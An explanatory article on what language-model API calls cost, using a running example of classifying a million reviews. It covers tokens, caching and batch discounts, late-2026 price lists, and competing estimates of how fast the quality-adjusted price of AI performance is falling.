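# The cost of running language models, and when simpler text-analysis methods are still cheaper

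## What is paid for when a language model reads a text?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other companies run such models in data centres and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send a text and get a reply.

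Much of the work customers send to language models is routine. A shop may want to know whether each of its reviews is favourable, or a political scientist may want a million posts sorted by topic. Researchers and companies did this work long before language models, using word lists and small statistical classifiers that cost almost nothing to run. A language model can usually do it without any training examples and handles phrasing that a word list misses, but the provider charges for every text. The price depends on what the provider counts and on how the machine processes the text.

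### Tokens

Providers charge by the token. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Rare words usually break into several tokens, so an English token averages about three quarters of a word.

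Each developer builds its own tokenizer, so the same text can produce different token counts, and two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to use. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may turn a text into up to 35% more tokens than the previous one did. A text of 150 tokens could become about 200, which would raise the bill by a third at the same price per token.

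### Reading at once, writing one token at a time

A model handles a call in two phases that use the hardware very differently.

The model first reads the prompt, which is everything the customer has sent, including both the instructions and the text. Each layer of the network adjusts its representation of every token using the tokens before it. Because the whole prompt is already available, the chip can process all 150 tokens together in one pass. It fetches the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory once and applies them to every token. The pass produces a probability for each possible next token, and the first token of the answer is chosen from these.

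The model cannot generate the rest of the answer in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it, so it has to run again for each one. It keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache, so each of these passes processes only one new token, but the chip must still fetch the parameters from memory again. A five-token answer to a 150-token prompt therefore takes five passes. The first reads the entire prompt and produces the first token, and each of the other four produces one more. During those four, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers out of memory while its arithmetic units sit idle.

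Providers recover much of this lost time by serving many customers at once. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so it needs about 2.4 milliseconds to fetch the parameters. Each fetch adds one token to every answer in progress. The chip can therefore generate at most about 420 tokens a second when it is working on one answer, and at most about 42,000 when it is working on a hundred. This spreads the chip's hourly cost over a hundred times as many tokens.

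Real gains are smaller than that, because each customer's cache takes up memory and time, and a large enough group will use all the capacity of the arithmetic units. Each answer also arrives more slowly as the group grows. The provider needs a hundred customers at the same moment, which is why utilisation (the share of a machine's possible output that is used during the time someone pays for it) matters so much to anyone who runs a model alone.

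V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses more of its parameters to write a token than to read one. Of its 552 billion parameters, it uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token (DeepSeek, 2026). An output token therefore takes about twice the arithmetic, but its price is four times that of an input token, and five times on the current models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A good part of the remaining gap is probably due to writing tokens one at a time, but providers may also set prices that do not follow their costs.

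### The categories on a price list

Providers publish a price per million tokens for each model, with separate rates for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes). Most add a third rate for cached input. When a call begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can load the intermediate results it computed earlier instead of recomputing them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the rate for cached input as a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

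Storing the text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store it for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Five-minute storage saves money after one reuse, because storing the text and rereading it once costs 1.35 times the input price, while two ordinary readings cost twice the input price. One-hour storage saves money after two reuses. On its Gemini API, Google has instead charged by storage time, for example $1.00 per million stored tokens per hour on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These rates matter most for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task and rereads the whole history at every step. The data scientist Max Woolf puts cached input at 96% to 99% of token spending on coding agents (Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

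Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output for batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that it may process when it has room, and Google offers the same discount on the Gemini API. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% for those with an eight-hour window. DeepSeek's off-peak rates are half its peak rates, and its published peak hours (01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays) are office hours in Beijing. These discounts make sense if the provider has machines that would otherwise be partly idle. Anthropic also charges more for speed. Its fast mode doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for up to 2.5 times the output speed, and serving customers in smaller groups is one way to get that speed.

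Buyers can overlook a few surcharges. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge 10% more on recent models to keep processing in a chosen region, which some firms must do by law or contract.

### The options

Someone with a pile of texts to classify in late 2026 has seven main options, four of which are large language models.

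- A frontier model is one of the most capable models on sale at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.
- A small-tier model is a provider's cheapest, which it sells for simple work in bulk; Anthropic suggests Claude Haiku 5.5 for classification, among other things.
- A hosted open-weight model has parameters that anyone may download, but a hosting company runs it and charges per token.
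- A self-hosted model is an open-weight model on hardware that the user rents or owns, so the user pays for machine hours however many tokens come out.
- A fine-tuned encoder is a small neural network of the BERT family (after a model that Google released in 2018), which its user trains further on labelled examples of one task.
- A linear classifier learns a weight for each word from labelled examples and adds up the weights of the words in a text.
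- A lexicon method looks the words up in a list with fixed values, applies a few rules and needs no training at all.

### The cost of one call

OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding up the results. DeepSeek uses the same rule. Without caching, that gives:

cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

For example, a short customer review and the instructions to the model ("Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word", plus any detail the task needs) come to 150 input tokens, and the answer with its formatting takes 5 output tokens. OpenAI's small-tier model, GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, one review costs $0.0000175, and a million reviews cost 150 × $0.10 + 5 × $0.50 = $17.50.

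The same million reviews cost $1,750 on GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model that OpenAI launched that month at $10 and $50. OpenAI still lists it at that price but has since added GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* likewise gives $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The standard job therefore now costs $1,400 at the frontier. Luna's price appears not to have changed. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists it at $0.10 and $0.50, and in late November OpenAI was still charging half those prices on Flex, a slower tier that it is winding down.

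Input makes up 86% of the review bill, because the model reads a lot and writes almost nothing. In most other uses, output makes up a larger share of the cost. In Anthropic's example of an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Output is less than a quarter of those tokens but 60% of their cost.

Caching does little for a prompt this short. When OpenAI introduced it in 2024, prompts had to reach 1,024 tokens to qualify, and with a minimum like that the review gets no discount. Caching saves much more when the instructions are long. If a detailed coding manual takes up 2,000 tokens and each text adds 50, a million texts on GPT-6 Luna cost $207.50 at the full input price, but about $27.50 with the manual cached, plus a small storage charge. Batch jobs, which return results later, are cheaper for prompts of any length. The million short reviews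 cost $8.75 as a batch job on Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same list price as Luna.

### List prices at the start of December 2026

The table gives the most recent list prices in dollars per million tokens, and the cost of processing a million reviews at those prices. The last column includes 500 reasoning tokens per review. The token counts are the same in every row, so the costs don't reflect differences between tokenizers.

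| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | A million reviews | With 500 reasoning tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $1,750 | $26,750 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1,400 | $21,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1,400 | $21,400 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $700 | $10,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $700 | $10,700 |
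| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $350 | $5,350 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $350 | $5,350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.025 | $1.50 | $45 | $795 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $25.50 | $325.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $17.50 | $267.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $17.50 | $267.50 |

The DeepSeek row uses the launch prices that Franzen (2026) reported in September in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*; at peak hours the job costs $51. The Google rows use prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. List prices can also go up. A promotion kept Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until 30 November. On 1 December the price doubled, which raised the cost of the million reviews from $350 to $700. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash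 will also double when its promotion ends at the end of the year.

Open-weight models have no single price, because any company with the hardware can host them. In October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 11 providers for one version of DeepSeek's model. One of them, Relace, charged $0.05 and $0.60. At those rates, reading the reviews would cost $10.50, well under the cost at DeepSeek's own rate. Some hosts also charge less for work that can wait. Doubleword's *deepseek v4 flash 0731* lists an older DeepSeek model at $0.09 and $0.18 in real time, and at $0.05 and $0.09 for work that can take up to 24 hours.

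These prices can change within days. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes calls on to competing hosts, the October version of V4.1-Flash cost $0.03 and $0.20 on 24 November and $0.15 and $0.60 two days later, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). The same million reviews would have cost $5.50 at the earlier prices and $25.50 at the later ones. A budget based on the lowest quoted price for an open model can therefore quickly become too low.

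### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer sees them; Google's price list describes output as "response and reasoning". When the answer is one word, reasoning can easily make up most of the bill. Where output costs five times as much as input, 35 reasoning tokens (about 26 words) double the cost of the review. Using 500 reasoning tokens multiplies the cost by about 15, from $17.50 to $267.50 per million reviews for GPT-6 Luna and from $1,400 to $21,400 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

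Whether a customer can avoid paying for reasoning depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and no setting that turns reasoning off, so the $1,750 for that model is best taken as a minimum. DeepSeek's API has had reasoning on by default, so a customer who doesn't change the setting pays for it. Users who host their own copy can choose. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on vLLM's widely used software for open models, shows how to turn reasoning off. It also cites DeepSeek's finding that an effort setting of 60 to 80, instead of the 100 used for its published scores, achieves most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens.

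A trial run is the most reliable way to estimate the bill. Google returns the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, so a few hundred real reviews will give a usable average. The choice of model affects the cost more than the reasoning does. At list price, Luna with 500 reasoning tokens per review costs less than GPT-6.2 Sol with none.

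## How fast is the price of a given level of performance falling?

Anyone who expects to process texts for several years needs to know how quickly prices are falling as well as what they are now, and the published estimates are very far apart. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, found in 2025 that the price of matching one particular test score had been falling 900-fold a year. Both estimates can be right because Zhu followed the same models from month to month, while Epoch AI looked at each date for the cheapest model that reached the score.

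The choice between such rates matters for a budget. If the $17.50 bill for a million reviews on GPT-6 Luna fell by 7% over the next year, it would come to about $16. If it fell 900-fold, it would come to two cents. (A 10-fold fall means that the new price is a tenth of the old one, which is the same as a fall of 90%.)

### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

Most estimates use the threshold method. The researcher picks a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. A new model changes the result only if it reaches that score at a lower price than any earlier model did.

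*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracks the price of reaching a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the hosting company Together.ai charged $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model with a similar score. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or 10-fold a year. For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

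These are rough figures. Appenzeller searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers can train a model on MMLU's questions, deliberately or by accident. A score of 42 is also low for a test where guessing gets about 25.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in March 2025 with six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. For each record score on a benchmark, the researchers fitted a trend to the lowest price of reaching that score over time. In these trends, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

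Epoch AI's rates depend on how it fits a line to the prices. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4 scored about 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. That is a 312-fold fall in price in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's rate for the same threshold is 40-fold a year, because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price, at $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08.

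The 900-fold rate appears to come from a much shorter record. Matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, a 62-fold fall in seven months. The trend is based on only four models, and extending it to a full year gives the 900-fold rate. The 9-fold rate seems to come from 18 months of data on matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on the coding test HumanEval. Some of the acceleration may still be real, since the median rate rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024. The researchers were unsure that the fastest falls would last.

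The method probably also overstates slightly how fast prices are falling, because benchmark scores are noisy. Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with those of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records their prices, and found that scores for the same model differed by 2.9 points on average. With that much noise, a weak, cheap model will sometimes score just above the threshold by luck, and its price then becomes the price for that level. This becomes more likely as more cheap models come out.

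### From the price of a token to the cost of an answer

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis because their extra tokens make the price per token a poor guide to what a correct answer costs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, instead measures the cost of running a benchmark. It compares models, reasoning settings and token limits to find the cheapest way to reach each score. A model that is cheap per token but reasons at length can then be compared with an expensive one that answers at once.

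On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. After a year at that rate, about 8% of the starting cost remains (0.53⁴), a roughly 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report that produced these figures, adds that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021.

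Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a model in its o3 series that could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question. They estimate that the price fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average rate they found.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one to offer a capability, and that competition and better technology soon remove that premium.

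Costs also fell faster on some subjects than on others, by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics problems (16- to 19-fold a year) and by 39% to 43% on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold). They do not always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An annual average would have been a poor guide to costs on that benchmark for most of the period.

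*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives an even higher estimate for the latest year. It uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and puts the price of a given level of capability at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, give one of the more cautious estimates, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. All of these estimates follow the cheapest model, though, and a buyer gets that price only by switching every time a cheaper one appears.

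### Matched-model and hedonic indices

Statistical offices instead want a single number for prices across a whole market, including products that are not the cheapest at any level of performance. Two kinds of index are relevant here, and a market with three models can illustrate both.

| Model | Test score | Price in January | Price in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 70 | $4 | $4 |
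| C | 60 | not yet on sale | $1 |

A matched-model index averages the change in each product's price since an earlier date. Products A and B cost the same in June as in January. Product C has no January price, so it drops out of the calculation, and the index shows no change.

A hedonic index is based on an estimate of how price depends on quality. In January, a model scoring 20 points higher on the test cost four times as much, so 10 extra points doubled the price, and a model scoring 60 would have cost $2. C costs half that, while A and B still fit the January pattern. Averaging the three price ratios (1, 1 and 1/2) on a logarithmic scale gives 2 to the power of −1/3, or 0.79, so the hedonic index has fallen by 21%.

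Under the threshold method, the cheapest model scoring at least 60 cost $4 in January (model B) and $1 in June (model C), a fall of 75%. With a threshold of 50 or 70, the price did not fall. Adding one new model therefore gives a measured fall of 0%, 21% or 75%, depending on the method and threshold, and all three figures are calculated correctly.

With real data, the statistician does the hedonic calculation as a regression:

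log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The month effects measure how the price changes over time for a model with constant capability.

The same thing happens on OpenAI's current price list, where GPT-6 Astra still costs what it did at launch. A matched-model index would show no change for it, although the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper. Zhu cites a 2018 study by Byrne and colleagues, which found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in microprocessor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on the market. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, with no hedonic adjustment, for software in its consumer price index.

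### What the indices show for 2025 and 2026

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from old copies of Artificial Analysis's pages in the Internet Archive. No single benchmark covers every model, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each model. The method, which comes from educational testing, accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

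Zhu reports rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.51 a year means that prices fall over the year to about 60% of their starting level (e^−0.51).

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7% a year, while the hedonic index that Zhu had chosen in advance fell by 40% a year. The hedonic estimate is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. On Zhu's central estimate, a matched-model index misses most of the fall. The average list price rose slightly over the period, but quality-adjusted prices fell because companies kept launching better models at about the same price as the ones they surpassed.

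Most of the fall came in a few sudden drops. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall, and models already on the market contributed almost nothing in either month. GPT-5 nano, then OpenAI's cheapest model, accounts for 43% of the September drop. DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model from China, accounts for 34% of the February drop. If Zhu had started measuring a month later, after the February drop, the annual rate would have been 0.43 instead of 0.51.

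After that the index stopped falling. From January to July 2026 it rose by about 5% overall, which is well within the margin of error of no change. This doesn't show that the price decline has ended, because Zhu's data end before most of the 2026 price cuts, including the launch of GPT-6 Luna in September. Cheap new small-tier models drove the index's movements in 2025, so an index that ran to December 2026 would probably show another sharp drop.

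Zhu has already revised the estimate once because of where the window ended. An earlier version of the paper used prices up to August 2026 and gave a rate of 0.73 a year, or 52%. But Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and nearly all the others from archived ones, and the two sources listed different sets of models. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The extra fall came from the change of source, so Zhu moved the end of the window back to July.

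### When models have seen the test

The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on how well it measures quality. If benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model will score above its real ability, and the researcher will mistake some of the excess for progress.

Zhu tested for leaked questions on the ten benchmarks, called anchors, that put older and newer models on the same scale. The test could be applied to nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if questions had leaked. This doesn't prove a leak, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

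Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it made the estimated price decline slower. How much slower depends on how Zhu allowed for error in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of error in capability | Fall per year, all ten anchors | Fall per year, six flagged anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 40% | 29% |
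| Statistical correction for the error | 53% | 30% |
| Error ignored | 59% | 32% |

The hedonic calculation uses the distances between models, which can change even when their ranking stays the same. Most of the change here came through β. With all ten anchors and the error ignored, sellers charged about 2.7 times as much for a model one standard deviation more capable. Without the flagged six, they charged only about 1.6 times as much. The average model gained nearly the same amount of capability either way, but each unit of capability was worth less money without those six, so the quality-adjusted price had fallen by less.

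Without the flagged anchors, two of the three intervals are consistent with no fall in prices. Quality-adjusted prices still likely fell faster than matched-model prices, because the central estimate is at least 4.7 times as fast under every treatment. The size of the difference is much less certain, and Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is correct.

### The price of a completed task

A lower price per token saves nothing if newer models use proportionally more tokens. So Zhu also built an index of the price per completed task, multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests.

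The evidence on whether the price per task is rising or falling is inconclusive. The estimated annual change in the log price is +0.31, +0.79 or −0.48, depending on the length of the regression window, and the interval around each estimate includes zero. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the earlier version of the paper.

This is weak evidence against a decline, because the data could hardly have detected one. Artificial Analysis measured the token counts once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations rest on a count taken later, so the index would miss any change in how many tokens a given model uses over its life. The series are also short, and the one Zhu had planned to rely on starts in March 2026, when per-token prices were flat.

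Zhu's per-task data can't show whether the cheapest price fell, because they lack most of the cheapest models. They include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Roodman's data between April 2025 and July 2026. They therefore can't be used to check the 13-fold fall that Roodman reports, even though both measure cost per answer.

### Cheap models and flagships

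An average can also hide differences between parts of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into tiers by market position and input price. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagships more than $5. The paper then fits a steady percentage decline to each tier's prices from 2020 to early 2026.

Prices in the economy tier halved every 1.10 years, and those in the middle tier every 1.55 years. The fitted halving time for flagships is 3.59 years, but the fit explains only 3% of the variation in their prices. Du attributes the lack of a clear trend to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 at many times the price of other models.

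The pattern is plausible, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. Du had only 62 prices across all three tiers, and the economy trend explains only 19% of the variation. The sorting into tiers is also inconsistent. The fitted curve for the middle tier starts at about $61, although the tier is supposed to end at $5, and GPT-4 is both an example of a flagship and the start of the mid-tier decline. The curves show what companies charged for whatever they were selling in each tier at the time, without holding quality constant.

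OpenAI's prices also support the finding about flagships. Appenzeller pointed out in 2024 that o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $40, so the price of OpenAI's best model has fallen by a third in five years, while the models have become much better.

### The estimates on one scale

The table converts the main estimates to the same units, from the slowest fall to the fastest.

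| Estimate | Period | Fall per year | Fold per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 7% | 1.07 | 10 years |
| Du, flagship tier (very poor fit) | 2020 – 2026 | 18% | 1.2 | 3.6 years |
| Du, middle tier | 2020 – 2026 | 36% | 1.6 | 19 months |
| Zhu, hedonic, chosen in advance | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 40% | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Du, economy tier | 2020 – 2026 | 47% | 1.9 | 13 months |
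| Zhu, hedonic, highest variant | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 59% | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old level | since 2023 | 79% | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Appenzeller | Nov 2021 – Nov 2024 | 90% | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Roodman, average | since 2023 | 92% | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Epoch AI, median | 2021 – early 2025 | 98% | 50 | 2.1 months |
| Roodman and Bye, new level | since 2023 | 98.7% | 75 | 1.9 months |

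The threshold estimates all show faster declines than the index estimates, but the difference in method explains only part of the gap. Zhu also applied the threshold method to the same data, tracking the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and by 57% a year for those above the top-quarter cutoff. Both rates are close to the hedonic results and far below 92%.

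Two other causes seem likely for the remaining gap. First, Zhu measured the price per token, while Roodman measured the cost per answer, which also falls when a newer model needs fewer tokens. Second, the level of performance matters. The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond happened over almost exactly the same months as Zhu's study, but it started from a score close to the best available in January 2025, when providers still charged a high premium for the first models to reach that level. Zhu's thresholds were levels that several models had already passed.

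Popularity could also explain some of the gap. Zhu's main index weights every listing equally, including expensive models that few people use. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a hedonic index fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted models by the tokens they processed. The 21-fold figure can't be applied to the whole market, because it covers one marketplace and one year, and prices in this subset fell much faster than in the full market even with equal weights. But it does suggest that the models people use have become cheaper faster than the average listing. None of these estimates includes discounts, so the prices businesses pay may have moved differently.

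### A buyer with a fixed, simple task

A shop that wants to sort its reviews into favourable and unfavourable needs a certain accuracy and gains little from anything beyond it. The threshold method suits the shop best, because it tracks the price of the cheapest model that is accurate enough. A hedonic index would also count improvements in science and coding, which don't help sort reviews. The matched-model rate of 7% applies to a shop that picks a model and never switches.

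The published threshold rates still need adjusting for sorting reviews, which is an old capability. The rates come mostly from hard benchmarks, and many are for levels of performance that were new at the time. The table shows how the cost of sorting reviews has changed if a model at the level of GPT-3.5 is good enough. It applies the lowest price at that level in Epoch AI's data, measured by MMLU, to a million reviews of 155 tokens each.

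| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens | A million reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | $3,100 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $310 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 | $116 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $78 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $20 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | $11 |

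These prices are averages that give input three times the weight of output. Processing reviews uses almost entirely input, so the actual cost would have been even lower where output is priced higher than input.

The cost fell nearly 300-fold in two years and has barely moved in the two years since. The same job costs roughly $9 to $18 on the cheapest current models, depending on the provider and the discount. These models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but the shop doesn't need the extra capability. Since late 2024, most of the progress in the cheapest models seems to have been better performance at about the same price.

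This comparison may leave out cheaper options. Du found small models from the company Liquid on OpenRouter at $0.01 per million input tokens in March 2026, which would make reading a million reviews cost $1.50. The shop would have to test whether a model that small is accurate enough, using a few hundred of its own reviews that someone has already labelled. It would also learn more about its own threshold from this test than from any score on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, and it could repeat the test whenever a cheaper model comes out.

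For most buyers, an error in the estimated rate now makes little difference to cost. If the price of GPT-6 Luna's level of performance fell 13-fold in the next year, the bill for a million reviews would drop from $17.50 to $1.35. At Zhu's hedonic rate, it would drop to $10.50. That difference of about $9 per million reviews becomes a serious sum only for someone who processes billions of them.

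## Why have prices fallen, and do they cover the cost of serving?

A provider can lower its price because answers cost less to produce, or because competition forces it to accept a smaller margin. The difference matters to anyone budgeting for several years, because engineers can keep finding savings after a provider has no margin left to cut. If investors are covering part of the cost, prices could rise again.

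### Separating technology from competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to measure how much each cause contributed. They took the lowest price that any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from old copies of Artificial Analysis's pages. They took each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's records. Multiplying the price by the number of tokens gives the cost of running the whole test, which Roodman also measured.

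They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. For each one they fitted the equation

log of cost = constant + a × logit(score) + b × time

where b gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). It stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.

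The main results exclude any model that was both more expensive to run and less accurate than an earlier one. Among the remaining models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The last figure rests on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall rate as 5- to 10-fold a year, a little below Roodman's 13-fold average.

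To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models alone. Any company with the hardware can host such a model, so hosts that charge much more than their costs should lose customers to cheaper ones. If that holds, a fall in the price of open models mostly reflects a fall in the cost of running them. The researchers then divided out hardware improvements, using an Epoch AI estimate that they read as a 30% (1.43-fold) fall in cost each year. They attribute the rest to better algorithms, by which they mean every technical improvement other than hardware.

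| Fold per year | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Better algorithms lowered costs about 3-fold a year, more than either of the other two causes did. Competition made little difference to costs on GPQA Diamond but a large difference on the mathematics problems.

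The 3-fold estimate is less certain than the agreement between the two benchmarks suggests, because the 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. The Epoch AI page the researchers cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% gain lowers costs 1.3-fold. Using 1.3 for the adjustment would raise the estimates for algorithms to about 3.5 and 3.6.

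The choice of models matters more. When the researchers kept every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware improvement alone. They suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. But some of the faster fall comes from the selection itself, which dropped models that were both worse and more expensive than earlier ones. The 3-fold rate describes the best-value models and probably overstates progress in the typical model.

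*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how AI might speed up AI research, using a rate of algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli reached this rate by pooling the GPQA Diamond figure, his main estimate, with three estimates based on training. He noted that the GPQA Diamond figure comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

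Costs fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. Simple work such as sorting reviews probably belongs near the lower end.

### What makes an answer cheaper to produce

In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided the technical improvements into those that reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token and those that reduce the cost of using each parameter. The number of parameters used per token matters most, because the arithmetic and the data fetched from memory both grow in proportion to it.

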